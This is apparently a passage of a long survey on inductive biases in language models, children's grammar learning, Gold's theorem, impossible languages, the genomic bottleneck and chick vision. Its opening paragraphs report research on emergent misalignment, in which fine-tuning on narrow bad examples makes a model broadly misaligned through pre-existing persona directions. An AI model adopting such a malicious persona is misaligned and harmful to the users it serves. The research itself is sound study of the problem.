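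*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes earlier work that argues for this on the grounds that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning. They found no strong run that both fitted the training data at least as well and behaved better on other questions. We would expect this if the broad solution is easier to reach, but a limited search cannot show that the narrow one is unreachable.

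*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares two explanations of why fine-tuning on bad examples of a narrow task causes broad misalignment. The first is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and adopts that character everywhere. The second is that the breadth is a side effect, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. The experiments used a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a small set of directions in its internal signals that were already related to character before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the signals throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training made it misbehave in up to 45% of cases. Removing the same directions from the gradient changed almost nothing, which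 seems to count against the side-effect explanation, at least in its simplest form.

The size and stability of the effect are in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. For example, whether a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once depended largely on the lengths of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the cause of the effect's breadth is still contested.

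If the character explanation is correct, it also illustrates Sterkenburg and colleagues' point that simplicity depends on the language of description. A network with random weights has no representation of a malicious author, so "be harmful in general" would be a very complicated function for it. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text by and about such people. It can reach the same behaviour through a small change along a direction it already represents, which makes the narrow lesson the more complicated function.

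## Language learning as a test of built-in structure

Nativists think that general biases, such as convolution, attention and a preference for simple functions, cannot account for everything people learn. They have argued this most fully for grammar, Chomsky's main example of "Plato's problem". Researchers can test this by withholding sentences from a network, which they could not do to a child for years.

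### The poverty of the stimulus

English forms many questions by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "is", to the front of the sentence. "The boy can dance" becomes "Can the boy dance?" A child who hears many such questions could explain them by either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

A child learning to form English questions could move either the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front of the sentence. The two rules give the same result on short sentences. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) show that they give different results on "The boy who is singing can dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Can the boy who is singing dance?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy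 who singing can dance?", which no English speaker would say. Children adopt the main-clause rule, even though it requires them to group words into phrases and the other rule only requires them to notice which auxiliary came first.

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus generalises from cases like this. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in steps close to these:

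1. To learn a language, a child has to find the right rules among many candidates.
2. The sentences children hear fit several of the candidates, and adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong.
3. Children reliably find the right rules anyway.
4. A purely general means of learning could not reliably tell the right rules from the others on this evidence.
5. Therefore children have biases specific to language that guide them to the right rules.

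Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and experiments support premise 3, although children learn more slowly than "reliably" may suggest. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, children aged about 3 to 4.5 correctly formed questions like the one about the singing boy 38% of the time, and children aged 4.5 to 6 did so 80% of the time.

Premise 2 is harder to establish. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang found that the sentences that would decide between the two question rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. The figure was about 0.2% in the broader collection of text that Yang and colleagues assembled. Even at that rate, a child who heard 10 million words of that text, or 1.4 million sentences, would hear about 3,000 deciding examples. Children may also learn from *indirect evidence*, sentences of other kinds that show that English groups words into phrases.

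The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Mitchell's argument about the unbiased learner shows that a child needs some bias, but not that the bias has to concern language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe two relevant experiments. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the first-auxiliary rule. Other networks, trained on the same data to predict the next word, learned the main-clause rule. Next-word prediction isn't specific to questions, so this is some evidence that a general change in the training objective can produce the right preference, though the data were artificial.

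### Gold's theorem

Some nativists have looked for a proof that children could not learn a language without a restricted set of candidate grammars. They most often cite a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967.

Gold imagined a learner that receives an endless list of sentences from one language. The list can be in any order and can repeat sentences, but every sentence of the language must eventually appear in it, and no others can appear in it. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct guess. To learn a class of languages, it must do this for every language in the class and every permitted list of that language's sentences. Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

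A toy case shows why. Let *L*₁ be the language whose only sentence is "ha", let *L*₂ contain "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, and let *L*∞ contain "ha" repeated any number of times. Suppose a learner can identify every one of the finite languages. We can then defeat it on *L*∞:

1. Repeat "ha" until the learner guesses *L*₁. It must do so eventually, because the list so far could be a list for *L*₁.
2. Add "ha ha", and repeat both sentences until it guesses *L*₂.
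3. Add "ha ha ha", and continue in the same way for ever.

Every sentence of *L*∞ eventually appears, so this is a permitted list for *L*∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. A learner that guessed *L*∞ at the start would avoid this problem, but if the language were really *L*₂, no sentence on the list would ever show that the guess was too large. A child who accepted too many kinds of question would have the same difficulty if nobody corrected her.

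Gold's theorem is sound, but its assumptions are too demanding for it to establish that children have an innate grammar. The learner has to cope with every list, including one arranged to mislead it, and parents don't talk to their children that way. It also has to identify the language exactly, so coming very close counts as failure. Finally, the theorem assumes a class that includes every finite language, so it doesn't apply to human languages if they are all infinite, as linguists generally hold. Excluding finite languages would restrict what children consider, but the proof doesn't require that restriction to be specific to language.

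Relaxing the assumptions changes the result. Kodner, Payne and Heinz point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that Gold's work also contained a proof that a learner can identify any computable language if a certain kind of computable process generates the list. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi obtained a similar result for sentences drawn from a computable probability distribution, although their ideal learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out.

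Kodner and colleagues reply that a learner working within a child's limits needs a restricted hypothesis space, because every known method of learning all computable languages takes impossible amounts of time and data. They are right that such a learner needs a strong bias, but a preference among hypotheses can reduce the number of examples it needs, just as a restriction can. The bound for learners with a prior showed this, and large networks generalise even though their hypothesis space excludes very little.

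### Networks as stand-ins for a neutral learner

Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, describe the experiment that would test the argument properly. Researchers would train a powerful learner, with no bias towards the piece of grammar in question, on the language a child hears, and check whether it acquires that grammar. If it does, the evidence was sufficient and the argument fails for that case. If it doesn't, and people do, then people must have some built-in structure that the learner lacked.

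Neural networks allow only an approximate test of built-in structure. Researchers can count the words a network trains on and delete any construction they choose, so they know its input far more precisely than they can know a child's from recordings of family conversation. But they can't assume that the network has no built-in biases. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment in which several kinds of network trained on a small data set that fitted both a rule about phrases and a rule about word order. Transformers and recurrent networks with attention adopted the rule about phrases, while recurrent networks without attention and convolutional networks adopted the rule about word order. The choice came from the architecture, so a transformer's success with grammar may be partly due to a helpful built-in bias.

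Lan and colleagues argue that because engineers have spent decades selecting networks that do well on language, any relevant bias in these networks is more likely to help than to hinder. Their failures are therefore more informative than those of a learner picked at random.

Measuring what a network has learned is also hard, because a language model gives probabilities, and a sentence can be likely without being correct. For example, people often make mistakes like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." Researchers therefore use *minimal pairs*, two sentences that are as similar as possible except that one breaks a rule. The network passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

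### Ten million words of English

Yang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on amounts of text that match estimates of what children hear. The estimates for the first five years range from about 6 to 60 million words, so the researchers used sets of 10, 30 and 50 million, plus a set of 100 million for comparison. In the three smaller sets, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including talk to children and film subtitles, and the rest was simple writing.

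Their test, PoSH-Bench, covers four constructions that nativists have often cited:

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
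| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An *island* is a phrase that a question word cannot move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". Binding concerns words like "herself", which must refer to someone in their own clause. "Want to" normally shrinks to "wanna", but not in a question about who will laugh, such as "Who do you want to laugh?"

For question formation and binding, the researchers could identify sentences that directly support the right rule, and they removed these from the sets of up to 50 million words, erring on the side of removing too much. For each of these two constructions, they checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences most likely to support the rule directly. They found none that did for question formation and six for binding. They had no such sentences to remove for the other two constructions.

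The table gives the results for transformers, along with those of a much simpler program, a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it:

| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Transformer, 100 million words, unfiltered | 5-gram model, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
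| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 45.3% |
| *Wanna* | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 77.4% |

With 10 million words, the transformers scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn regularities about phrases from indirect evidence alone. The 5-gram scores in the last column make this doubtful for two of the constructions. A 5-gram model cannot represent a phrase longer than a few words, yet it did better than the transformer on question formation and equally well on *wanna*. A score slightly above chance on these pairs may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together rather than any grasp of structure.

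Binding provides better evidence. The 5-gram model stayed below chance at every size, while the transformer improved to 65.1% after training on 50 million words that contained almost no direct evidence of the rule. But the improvement came from pairs with sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", on which the transformer scored 79.9%. It scored 50.3% when another person appeared inside the subject, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

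Results were worst for question formation, the classic case. Even with 100 million words and all the deciding sentences left in, the transformers were at chance. Restoring those sentences to the 50-million-word set made practically no difference (54.1% with them, 53.8% without). This counts against a simple version of the nativist argument, in which a general learner fails only because the deciding sentences are missing, since these networks had the sentences and could not use them. It counts equally against the claim that ordinary text is enough for a general learner.

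Training on much more text helps. The original GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger transformers here but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on question formation. GPT-5.4, asked directly which sentence was grammatical, got more than 90% right on every part of the test. So transformers can learn these constructions, but they need far more text than a child. In one study, children of about six got 89.4% right on binding, compared with 73.1% for the network trained on 100 million words, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

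Yang and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap by giving small transformers three biases that earlier research had proposed. They trained each version on 10 million words.

- One version first trained on strings of matching brackets, which contain nested structure but no words.
- Another had its attention guided by each sentence's grammatical structure, so that words close together in the structure attended more to each other.
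- A third could at first attend mainly to recent words, and the limit relaxed as training went on. This imitates a child's short memory, which some psychologists think helps children learn.

The version with guided attention did best on three broad tests of grammar. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Guided attention helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, where combining brackets with limited memory helped.

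Nativists can say that these were the wrong biases, and the experiment tested only one way of building in each. But it does show that general competence in grammar and success on the disputed constructions do not always go together. The guided version is also an odd model of an innate bias, because a separate program gave the network the structure of each training sentence, which is information no child gets.

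### Gaps that depend on other gaps

A longer-running dispute concerns *wh-movement*, the rule that puts words such as "who" and "what" at the front of a clause. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", there is a gap after "with" where a name would otherwise stand, and "who" is its *filler*. Each requires the other. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested several language models on such sentences and found that the models expected gaps after fillers, but much less so inside islands, the parts of a sentence that wh-movement cannot move words out of. They concluded that a learner without linguistic biases could acquire wh-movement from the available evidence, which would remove one of the main examples of a poor stimulus.

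Lan and colleagues accept that the models succeed on simple sentences but object that wh-movement has exceptions which the tests left out. Sometimes a gap inside an island becomes acceptable because there is another gap outside it. Linguists call this a *parasitic gap*:

- Grammatical: I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.
- Ungrammatical: I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.

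The grammatical sentence is about a person who will be annoyed that John is talking to them. *Across-the-board movement* is similar, but the gaps are in two clauses joined by "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

The researchers generated thousands of such pairs and tested seven models. The smallest was trained on 8.6 million words or word pieces, which they equate with ten months of a child's experience, and the largest on 402 billion, or more than 36,000 years. A model passed if, after "annoy", it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you". GPT-3 did best, passing on 40.9% of the pairs for parasitic gaps and 71.6% of those for across-the-board movement. The other models scored at most 18.1% and 30.1% respectively, so they usually gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

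That may be unfair to the models, because "you" is such a common word that it could win whatever the grammar. Lan and colleagues therefore used a second measure, following Wilcox, Futrell and Levy. The *surprisal* of a word is −log P(word), which is higher for less likely words. They calculated

Δ = surprisal of "you" − surprisal of "soon"

once after a beginning with the filler "who", and once after a matching beginning with "that" and no gap. The model passes if Δ is larger with the filler. Suppose, to take invented figures, that after "who" it gives "soon" a probability of 0.02 and "you" 0.10, and after "that" it gives them 0.005 and 0.20. With logarithms to base 2, Δ is −2.3 with the filler and −5.3 without it. The model still prefers "you" in both cases, but the filler has moved it in the right direction, so it passes.

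Nearly all the models scored higher on this measure, but only the two trained on the most text did convincingly well. GPT-2, trained on the equivalent of about 730 years of speech, stayed below 80%. A transformer trained on a portion of Wikipedia equivalent to eight years of input scored 56.7% on across-the-board movement and 14.4% on parasitic gaps.

These failures show that the models do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but they do not yet support it, since the models might simply be poor learners. To separate the two explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 simple sentences to the Wikipedia text, including examples of the missing constructions, and trained the transformer again:

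| Construction and measure | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, "soon" preferred | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, filler raises Δ | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, "soon" preferred | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, filler raises Δ | 56.7% | 97.2% |

If the transformer can do much better with richer text, then its failure was at least partly due to the text. People succeed with input that is presumably no richer in these constructions, so they must start with something the transformer lacks, which is the conclusion of the original argument.

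Lan and colleagues rightly call this support tentative. They retrained the network only once. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, which makes pure memorisation less likely, but they used the same frame, "I know who John's…", and some of the same words. The network might have learned little more than that "who" early in a sentence makes "soon" more likely later, a possibility the researchers mention and set aside. Most importantly, the experiment shows that the network can learn from direct examples, but a better learner might have worked out the constructions from indirect evidence already in the original text.

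PoSH-Bench, which Wilcox later worked on with other colleagues, reaches a more qualified conclusion than his work with Futrell and Levy. It concludes that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these generalisations, but that learning them as efficiently as a child does requires biases the tested networks lacked. Futrell, writing later with Mahowald, counts Lan and colleagues' experiments as part of a productive line of research in which challenges to early results lead to better tests. Futrell and Mahowald also warn against assuming that current models are as good as such models will get. This is a reasonable defence of the method, and Lan and colleagues agree that a future learner might succeed, but the original claim about wh-movement still lacks the evidence it needs.

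Ziv and colleagues found another failure that is harder to interpret. English speakers say "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?", although they can keep or drop "that" in "Who did you say that Sue loves?" One study of 11,308 utterances addressed to children found only 13 questions of the "loves Sue" kind without "that" and none with it. Eight models scored around chance on this contrast. One of them, Llama 3.2, had trained on about 9 trillion words and word pieces, which would take a child more than 800,000 years to hear. A shortage of evidence is therefore unlikely to explain its failure, and a fault in the model or the test is more likely. So a model's failure does not by itself show that children hear too little evidence to learn the contrast.

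### Impossible languages

Nativists also expect an innate grammar to make some languages impossible, or at least very hard, to learn. No known human language forms questions by reversing the sentence or marks a verb by placing a syllable exactly four words after it. If networks learn languages with such rules as easily as English, then they lack whatever prevents human languages from having those rules. Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

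In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In others, they applied the same reordering to every sentence of a given length. They also reversed all or part of each sentence, and replaced the ending of verbs such as "cleans" with a separate marker placed after the next four words, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

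The researchers measured learning by *perplexity*, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next item. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely items. The models learned ordinary English faster than the impossible versions and reached lower perplexities on it. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed rearrangements. Models trained on the counting rule also gave higher probabilities to misplaced markers than models whose markers came directly after the verb. The counting-rule models still learned the rule to some extent and developed a fairly tidy internal mechanism for it.

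Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object in their commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the difficult languages are simply more complex or random. They are right about languages with random word order. Even a perfect learner could not predict the order, so its perplexity would be higher than for English.

The objection fails for the fixed rearrangements. Anyone who knows the scheme can turn each sentence back into the original, so each rearranged sentence is exactly as probable as the English sentence it came from. A perfect predictor would therefore predict both languages equally well, and the difference that Kallini and colleagues measured must come from a bias towards English over these alternatives that GPT-2 has before training.

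Which bias it is becomes clearer from the languages that gave it little trouble. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the tests with several models. The figures show how much higher the perplexity was than for a matching version of normal English:

| Altered English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
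| Fixed rearrangement for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Verb marker four words late | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
| Whole sentence reversed | +1.1% | −0.5% | not reported |

Reversed English is about as strange to a person as the other versions, but GPT-2 learned it almost as easily as normal English. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words next to each other, while other rearrangements separate them. This fits what Futrell and Mahowald call a bias towards *information locality*, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Human languages have this property, so the bias helps a network learn them. It would also suit any other sequence in which nearby items are related, and it is not a bias towards rules about phrases.

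Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely on meaning more than on grammar. In their table, the gap does shrink with model size wherever the original sentence is recoverable. But they fine-tuned the billion-weight models after ordinary pretraining, so these models already knew English and mainly had to learn how the new version differed from it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the bias of an untrained network.

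Tests on other languages gave mixed results. Ziv and colleagues trained transformers on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew and on altered versions of each. Partial reversal made learning harder in the three languages for which they report it, as Kallini and colleagues had also found. But the models learned completely reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew more easily than normal English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) likewise found no stable boundary between real and impossible languages, because each language's scores were closer to those of its own impossible variants than to those of other real languages.

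Comparisons between languages are hard to interpret because perplexity also depends on the text's subject matter and on how a program divides words into pieces. Comparing versions of the same language avoids this problem, and one such comparison also counted against the networks. Ziv and colleagues swapped the first and third words of every sentence, a rule no human language has, and the networks learned the altered version more easily than the original in each of the four languages. The swap moves only two words in a sentence, so it disturbs locality very little and would not be much harder to learn for a network whose main bias is towards locality.

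People may be able to learn impossible languages, although the dispute assumes they cannot. Futrell and Mahowald point to an experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Another commentary, *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis and colleagues, 2025), cites the same research for the opposite purpose, because a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the two kinds of rule. Both descriptions can be true if people can work out an impossible rule as they would a puzzle, without using the abilities that a child uses to learn to talk. In that case, learning an impossible language does not by itself distinguish an artificial neural network from a person, and one would also have to compare how they learn it.

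In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose changing a network's architecture step by step until the tests show that it separates possible from impossible languages better. They would then ask whether people have a bias like the one that produced the improvement.

### Whether language models refute Chomsky

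In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi published "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". According to Kodner and colleagues, he argued that a learner does not need an innate grammar, because language models have learned grammar even though their architecture is "relatively unconstrained". He acknowledged that the models used enormous amounts of text, but expected that methods for training them on very small data sets would inevitably improve.

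Kodner and colleagues object that language models may do what people do by different means, much as understanding how an aeroplane flies doesn't explain how birds fly. They also argue that a scientific theory should explain its subject in terms people can understand, which a network with billions of weights does not do. Finally, they argue that researchers need an account of human abilities, which linguists provide, before they can test whether a model has them.

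Kodner and colleagues' most important objection is about data. Children hear at most about 10 million words a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion words and word pieces. Even if a model learns grammar from GPT-3's training text, that doesn't refute Chomsky's argument, which was about what can be learned from the language a child hears. Results since then mostly support Kodner and colleagues on this point. Small transformers trained on about as many words as a child hears remain far behind children on question formation and binding, although they have learned part of the disputed grammar, which is more than the strictest nativists would have predicted.

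Kodner and colleagues go further and argue that if small models ever succeed, it will be because somebody built in the right biases, which they suggest would be some form of Universal Grammar. But every learner needs biases, so counting any useful bias as Universal Grammar would make nativism true by definition. The argument leaves out the nativist claim that the biases are specific to language. A bias towards information locality, for example, would help a child learn to talk, but few empiricists would object to it.

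Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position in their April 2026 reply to some 25 commentaries on an earlier article of theirs. They say that linguistic theories remain the best description of what speakers can do and that language models do not replace them. They think the models cast doubt on the assumption that innate biases must be narrow and absolute, like a few switches that a child sets to one position or the other, but not on innate biases as such. The biases of large networks are *soft*, meaning that they make some grammars less probable without excluding them. Futrell and Mahowald add that soft biases in people "may well be innate and language-specific".

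In the terms used for other learners, a hard bias is a restriction and a soft bias is a preference. A child with a hard bias could not consider the first-auxiliary rule. A child with a soft bias could adopt it, but would need far more evidence than for the main-clause rule. Both children would learn English correctly from the same few sentences, so how quickly children learn does not show which kind of bias they have. It is slightly easier to explain how people learned impossible Italian if the bias is soft.

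Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, the latter a co-author of Kodner's, object that the distinction between soft and hard makes little sense, because every learner has a fixed set of hypotheses it can consider, which is a hard limit. Futrell and Mahowald answer that such limits exist but explain very little about large networks, because so many functions within the limits fit any training set. The experiments in which networks memorised random labels support their answer.

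Whether a bias is innate, whether evidence can override it, and whether it is specific to language are separate questions. An inborn preference for moving the main auxiliary would vindicate Chomsky on the most important point, even if enough evidence could override it, but an inborn preference for nearby words would not. Transformers have a preference for nearby words before training, and results on PoSH-Bench suggest that it isn't enough for them to learn questions as children do. The difference might be that children have a bias about grammar, but it might also come from things these networks never had, such as hearing speech, experiencing the world people talk about, and having someone reply.

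## Built-in structure that was itself learned earlier

Plato held that the slave boy's seemingly inborn knowledge was learned in former lives, but that earlier learning would itself need explaining. Anyone who explains a child's bias about grammar by pointing to an earlier time faces the same objection.

Animals and networks do have such a past. An animal inherits a genome shaped by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years. A network may start from weights from earlier training, and engineers chose its architecture after seeing how other architectures performed. Whether such a past explains anything depends on how much it could pass on, and on how the earlier process worked without the structure it is supposed to have produced.

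### How much a genome can pass on

The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Deer mice of one species, reared by foster mothers of another, dig burrows like those of their biological parents. But a genome is small compared with a brain, a mismatch Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. His arithmetic for humans runs as follows:

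1. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
3. Picking out the neuron at the far end of a connection, from 10¹¹ candidates, takes log₂ 10¹¹ bits, or about 37.
4. A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

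Zador estimates that the genome is too small to hold the brain's wiring diagram by a factor of a million or more. His own figures give a slightly smaller factor, but the conclusion is the same: the genome must instead contain rules for growing the wiring. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" takes only a few words and is enough to specify the wiring of a brain of any size.

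The roundworm *C. elegans* is an exception because its genome is large enough that it could list every connection between its neurons. Recording which pairs of its 302 neurons connect takes about 91,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

The bottleneck limits how much structure can be inborn, but not its subject, so what people are born with need not be general. Rats, for example, are born with a specific aversion to fox urine. A grammar the length of a long book would take up roughly a thousandth of the human genome's capacity, so storage limits don't rule out Chomsky's Universal Grammar. They do rule out anything like the knowledge of everything that Plato attributed to the soul.

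### Compressing a network's starting weights

Rules for wiring a grid are easy to write. It is less obvious that short rules could produce a brain that already does something useful. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with artificial networks. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one:

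1. Give every unit in the large network a label of ten binary digits.
2. Feed the small network the labels of two units. Its output becomes the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every connected pair produces the whole large network.
3. Train the large network briefly on its task.
4. Train the small network to reproduce the weights that resulted, generate the large network afresh, and go round again.

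For handwritten digits, the researchers repeated the cycle 500 times. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one 1,973, a 322-fold compression. A large network newly generated by the small one read 94% of test digits correctly before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured more than the typical size of the weights.

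These networks had innate knowledge but were no better at learning. On a harder task, sorting photographs into ten categories, a network generated with 92-fold compression started at 76% accuracy, but then improved no faster than a randomly started network that had reached the same level. The researchers had hoped that compression would also extract features useful for other tasks, but a network that could read digits from the start learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a randomly started one.

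Transfer worked better from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. When the researchers carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the trained weights. Carrying over the last two layers slowed learning, apparently because they contained information specific to the subjects of the photographs, such as aeroplanes and cats, while the early layers contained more general information about images.

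Compression also changed what a simulated cheetah did when rewarded for running fast. Cheetahs trained from random weights often found odd solutions, such as sliding on their backs. Those whose starting weights came from a compressed genome ran normally from the first episode. In stronger gravity, they adapted much faster than cheetahs that started with the uncompressed weights. The compressed genome was apparently too short to encode the odd solutions, much as a bias toward simple functions keeps a network from fitting noise.

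The experiments show that a small genome can hold a useful ability, but not that evolution could have found such a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues passed each generation's trained weights back to the genome, a form of Lamarckian inheritance that they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Their largest compression, for a video game, was about 3,570-fold, far below the 600,000-fold that a human brain needs. They argue that larger networks should compress further, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of units.

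Later work extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so it literally supplies a prior. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to recurrent networks and reports that the generated networks handle increasing task difficulty better than directly trained ones.

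### Chicks and networks in the same room

An animal that performs well soon after birth may have inherited the ability or learned it very quickly. Researchers can test this with newborn chicks because they can control everything the chicks see. In a study by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent a week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, turning back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks recognised the object from 11 viewpoint ranges they had never seen. That seems a great deal to learn from one object, and nativists have taken such results as strong evidence that the ability is inherited.

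But the chicks need suitable experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a solid-looking object recognised it later, while chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object did not.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the same thing from the same room. They built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what an artificial agent saw as it moved around. They trained convolutional networks on these images without labels, froze the weights, and fitted a simple classifier to test whether the networks' internal signals distinguished the chick's object from an unfamiliar one. Accuracy for five training methods ranged from 68.5% to 82.6% on viewpoints the classifier had not been trained on,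 compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of that came from the architecture alone. The researchers compared untrained networks with networks trained by the most successful of the methods:

| Network | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | about 80% |

Networks with more built-in structure had less to learn but ended up performing no better. The comparison with the chicks also somewhat favours the networks, because the classifier normally received labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, while the chicks received no labels. When the classifier had labelled pictures from only one range, the networks did worse but stayed well above chance.

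Convolution could still explain the earlier results, so Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, used transformers, which they call "generic" because nothing in them is specific to objects, shape or space. The networks learned to give similar responses to views that occurred close together in time. Before training, they grouped objects by colour. After training on 80,000 views from a room with one object, all but the smallest grouped new objects by shape.

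Shuffling the order of the views prevented this, and removing the agent's head movements or its travel from place to place mostly prevented it too. Convolutional networks still succeeded under nearly all of these restrictions except the shuffling. Richer experience could replace built-in structure, as with the vision transformers that needed hundreds of millions of photographs, but here all of the experience came from a single white room.

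Calling the transformers "generic" understates the help they had. During training, the researchers showed them altered copies of the images, some in grey and some with the colours changed. A network that has to treat a picture and its grey copy as the same thing is strongly pushed towards ignoring colour. When the researchers trained networks on video from head-mounted cameras without the alterations, the networks kept grouping by colour. Adding either colour alteration was enough to change this, but blurring, cropping and flipping had no effect.

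The researchers then found a natural substitute. A filter that imitated the human retina, with colour in a small central region and grey around it, also produced grouping by shape. If brains work like this, part of what makes people see shapes is in the eye. By Mitchell's definition, the retina biases the learner towards shape, though an anatomist wouldn't call it knowledge of shape.

The agents in both of these studies moved as the researchers directed, whereas a chick chooses where to look. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), machines that had to develop their own behaviour did much worse. Only some became attached to the object as chicks do, and machines with identical architectures turned out very differently in the same simple room, while most of the chicks developed the same ability. So the visual experience is probably rich enough to learn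 from, but chicks seem to inherit something that makes the learning reliable.

### Whether training a language model is evolution

Pandey and his co-authors describe learning as small-scale evolution, in which random weights provide the variation and experience selects among them. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) take the comparison much further. They argue that training a language model is very fast evolution rather than learning, and that the dispute over whether language models refute Chomsky rests on confusing the two.

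In their account, the possible settings of the weights are the population, and each step of gradient descent is a small mutation. Human text is the environment, and a setting survives if it predicts that text well. They estimate that reading GPT-3's training text would take about 2,855 years, which is the time needed to read 300 billion words at 200 a minute without a break. On this view, a trained model corresponds to a species rather than a child, so its command of grammar is not evidence of how children acquire grammar. The architecture is a "digital genome" that engineers wrote, so the argument that children need no innate structure because language models have none also rests on a false premise about the models.

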